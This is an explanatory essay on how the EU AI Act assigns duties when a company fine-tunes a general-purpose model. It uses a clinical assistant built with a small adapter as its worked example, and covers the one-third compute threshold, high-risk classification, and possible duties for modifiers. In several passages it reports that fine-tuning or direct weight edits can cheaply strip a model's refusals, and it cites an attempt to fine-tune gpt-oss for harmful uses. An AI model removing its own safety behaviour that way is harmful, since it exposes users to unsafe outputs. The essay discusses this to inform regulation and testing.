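The FDA concentrates on the finished device. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that companies build from them. The clinical company's base is a model. Its assistant, which combines the base with an adapter, a prompt and filters, is a system. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. One product can therefore have two providers, and the company has to work out which duties are its own:

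| Question | What mainly decides it | Answer for the clinical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the base a general-purpose model? | Its training compute and the kind of output it generates | Yes |
| Does the adapter make the company the provider of a new model? | The compute that went into the change | No |
| Is the finished system high-risk? | What the system is for | Probably, if it advises on doses |
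| Has someone substantially modified the system? | Whether the provider planned the change, and how it affects compliance | Possibly, whenever the adapter or base changes |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It kept the definition of a substantial modification but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

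### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Exceptions include large models that can only transcribe speech.

For many large language models, the training compute C is roughly

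C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training. Suppose the clinical company's base has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the base is a general-purpose model. It is well below 10²⁵ operations, the point above which a model normally counts as posing "systemic risk" and its provider must also evaluate it for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

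The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. For this base, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

If the company trains its adapter on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 discharge letters of 500 tokens each, the formula gives

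6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

That is 1/500,000 of the threshold. The true figure is even lower, because LoRA training doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. The company would need 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion letters, to reach the threshold by full fine-tuning.

If a company doesn't know the base's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base poses systemic risk. The adapter's training compute would be about 70,000 times smaller than even the lower threshold. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's own service may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers who controls the weights.

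A company that does cross the threshold has to document its modification, but not the whole model again, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the base model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company must notify the European Commission and take on all the risk duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

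### Small modifications with large effects

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety behaviour changes. The medical model that Seth and colleagues repaired had lost about a third of its refusals, although its fine-tuning used very little compute compared with the original training. Someone can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, with hardly any training, and adding a prompt or a search tool requires none.

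Compute is also an unreliable guide to capability, and capability is part of the Commission's own test. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a company could significantly change what a model can do and stay far below the one-third threshold.

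The case for the threshold is mostly practical. A company can calculate it before training, and an inspector can check the sum. If the test were a drop in refusals, every modifier would have to run an evaluation to find out whether it had any duties, and the answer could depend on which judge scored the refusals. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more harshly. The Commission also concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today, and says it may change its approach.

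A lower threshold might not improve safety much. For models below the systemic-risk level, a company that crosses the threshold takes on documentation and copyright duties, but its modified model doesn't have to meet a set refusal rate. If the Commission set the threshold low enough to catch a discharge-letter adapter, thousands of companies would have to describe their training data, and some might still never test their models with harmful requests. The one-third threshold is a defensible way to decide who documents a model, but it would be a mistake to treat a modification below it as safe.

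### The finished system

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses that include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and serving as a safety component in a product, as in robot-assisted surgery. One base model could therefore be part of both a high-risk loan assistant and a low-risk translation app.

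The clinical assistant would probably be high-risk because of medical device law. AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. Software that advises doctors on doses usually needs one. The letter-drafting function is harder to classify. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health, as a wrong dose in a discharge letter could. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

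The company is the system's provider because it sells the assistant under its own name, however small its adapter is. Before the sale, a conformity assessment has to show that the whole system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and the company is responsible for showing this. Evidence from the base model can support that assessment but doesn't replace it.

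Another company can take over these duties later if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or puts another system to a high-risk use, according to the summary of the rule in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). A hospital that buys the clinical assistant and trains its own adapter on top could become the provider of the modified system.

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. The definition doesn't depend on compute, so an adapter trained with 500,000 times less compute than the threshold for creating a new model provider can still trigger a new assessment of the system.

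This is closer to how satellite engineers treat a modified part. As in an FDA change control plan, the company can use the first assessment to describe in advance how it will retrain its adapter, but updates to a hosted base are harder to cover. The company also has little official help in judging which changes affect compliance. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, of those meant to support the high-risk rules.

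### What the base developer has to share

The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The clinical company could use this agreement to obtain a statement of evidence, a pinned version and enough notice of updates to run its retest. It would then see the information directly, which an FDA master file wouldn't guarantee.

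The exemption for suppliers of free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models, so on paper the developer of an open-weight base needs an agreement with each company that builds a high-risk system on it. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that anyone can download. Developers of genuinely open models without systemic risk are exempt from the separate duty to supply documentation to companies that build on them, so a company that picks one of these models may get less information.

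When a new provider takes over a system, as the hospital might, the original provider has to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company selling a general chatbot could easily avoid these duties by adding that sentence to its terms of use, and still expect hospitals to buy the product.

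Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use "avoision" to mean conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives companies a strong motive to avoid it. They also mention earlier criticism that companies can game compute thresholds, although the clinical company has no need to, because its compute is 1/500,000 of the limit.

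### Relying on a similar model's assessment

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains something close to inheritance of safety evidence. It applies to models with systemic risk, so it wouldn't help with the 8-billion-weight base. A provider that has signed the Code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. It can then skip some of the work, notably evaluation by independent outsiders. The main conditions are roughly these:

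- The reference model has normally been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result.
- The provider knows the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well.
- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from negligible error.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk.

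A satellite engineer would recognise most of this list. Requiring a full assessment of the reference model prevents long chains in which each model is accepted because it resembles the one before, as ECSS's rule on similarity does for equipment. Looking for new routes to harm is like checking that the new launch is no rougher than the old one. But ECSS allows qualification by similarity only for unmodified items, whereas the Code allows it for a different model. The Code partly compensates by requiring some new measurements, which makes its procedure closer to a small delta qualification.

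Its weak point is that the quick tests measure capability but not refusals. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without raising any capability score, and then only the last condition would stop the provider from relying on the reference model. That condition concerns known differences, and a provider that hasn't measured the new model's refusals may not know they have changed. The provider could hardly call the loss unforeseeable, since much published evidence shows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Adding a refusal test to the list would be safer.

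Signing the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but only official European standards create a legal presumption that the provider has complied. In October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### Should modifiers have direct safety duties?

Williams and colleagues consider whether governments should regulate companies that modify models, which they call downstream developers. Their main argument in favour is that a modifier can undo safeguards that the law required the base's developer to build. If modifiers had legal duties of their own, a regulator could act against them directly instead of hoping that the base's developer would notice. Well-meaning companies would also know what the law required of them, and even a simple register would show regulators who is modifying which models.

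One argument against requiring modifiers to write safety cases is that there may not be enough experts to write them well or check them. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance costs also weigh most on small companies, which might leave the market or ignore the rules. Finally, modifiers may know too little about the base model to find the risks they have created. This last objection is serious for dangerous capabilities in biology, which need specialist tests. It is weaker for refusals, because the clinical company can compare its product with the base without knowing how the base was trained.

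The law could put the duty on the base model's developer instead, which usually has more money and expertise. It could require the developer to test likely modifications, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning on its own service, or leave a "buffer" in its safety case for what customers might do. A buffer is much like a qualification margin, and OpenAI's attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss for harmful uses shows that a developer can try to measure one. But no developer can foresee every modification, and monitoring is impractical once the weights are public. A developer responsible for its customers' changes might also forbid useful fine-tuning or keep their data longer than it should.

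Contracts are a lighter alternative. A licence can prohibit certain modifications and settle which company pays if something goes wrong. That works for companies that deal with each other directly, such as the clinical company and the developer that licenses the base to it, but it does little about a stranger who downloads the file and ignores the licence. A patient harmed by bad advice could still sue under tort law for failure to take reasonable care, but only after the injury. The patient would also have to prove that one company's carelessness caused the harm, with little information about how either had built its part.

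Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and, where governments regulate base developers, requiring those developers to plan for modifications. They would later place direct duties on a small group of modifiers if evidence of harm justified them. A company would be in this group if it had modified an already regulated base model and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. It would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

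This test fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than a test based on compute does, because it can apply to an adapter of any size. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", which gives companies a reason not to retest. Suppose the clinical company's adapter lowers refusals by 30 points. The company has new duties if it learns this from a retest, but without one it can say that it didn't know. The condition about other reasons to believe makes that defense harder, since the research is public, but a company could still dispute what it ought to have read.

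A more direct rule would require a short refusal test on any modified version of a regulated model. Sending 1,500 harmful requests to both the base model and the modified version costs little compared with a conformity assessment. The rule could apply only to companies that sell the modified version, which would spare researchers and hobbyists.
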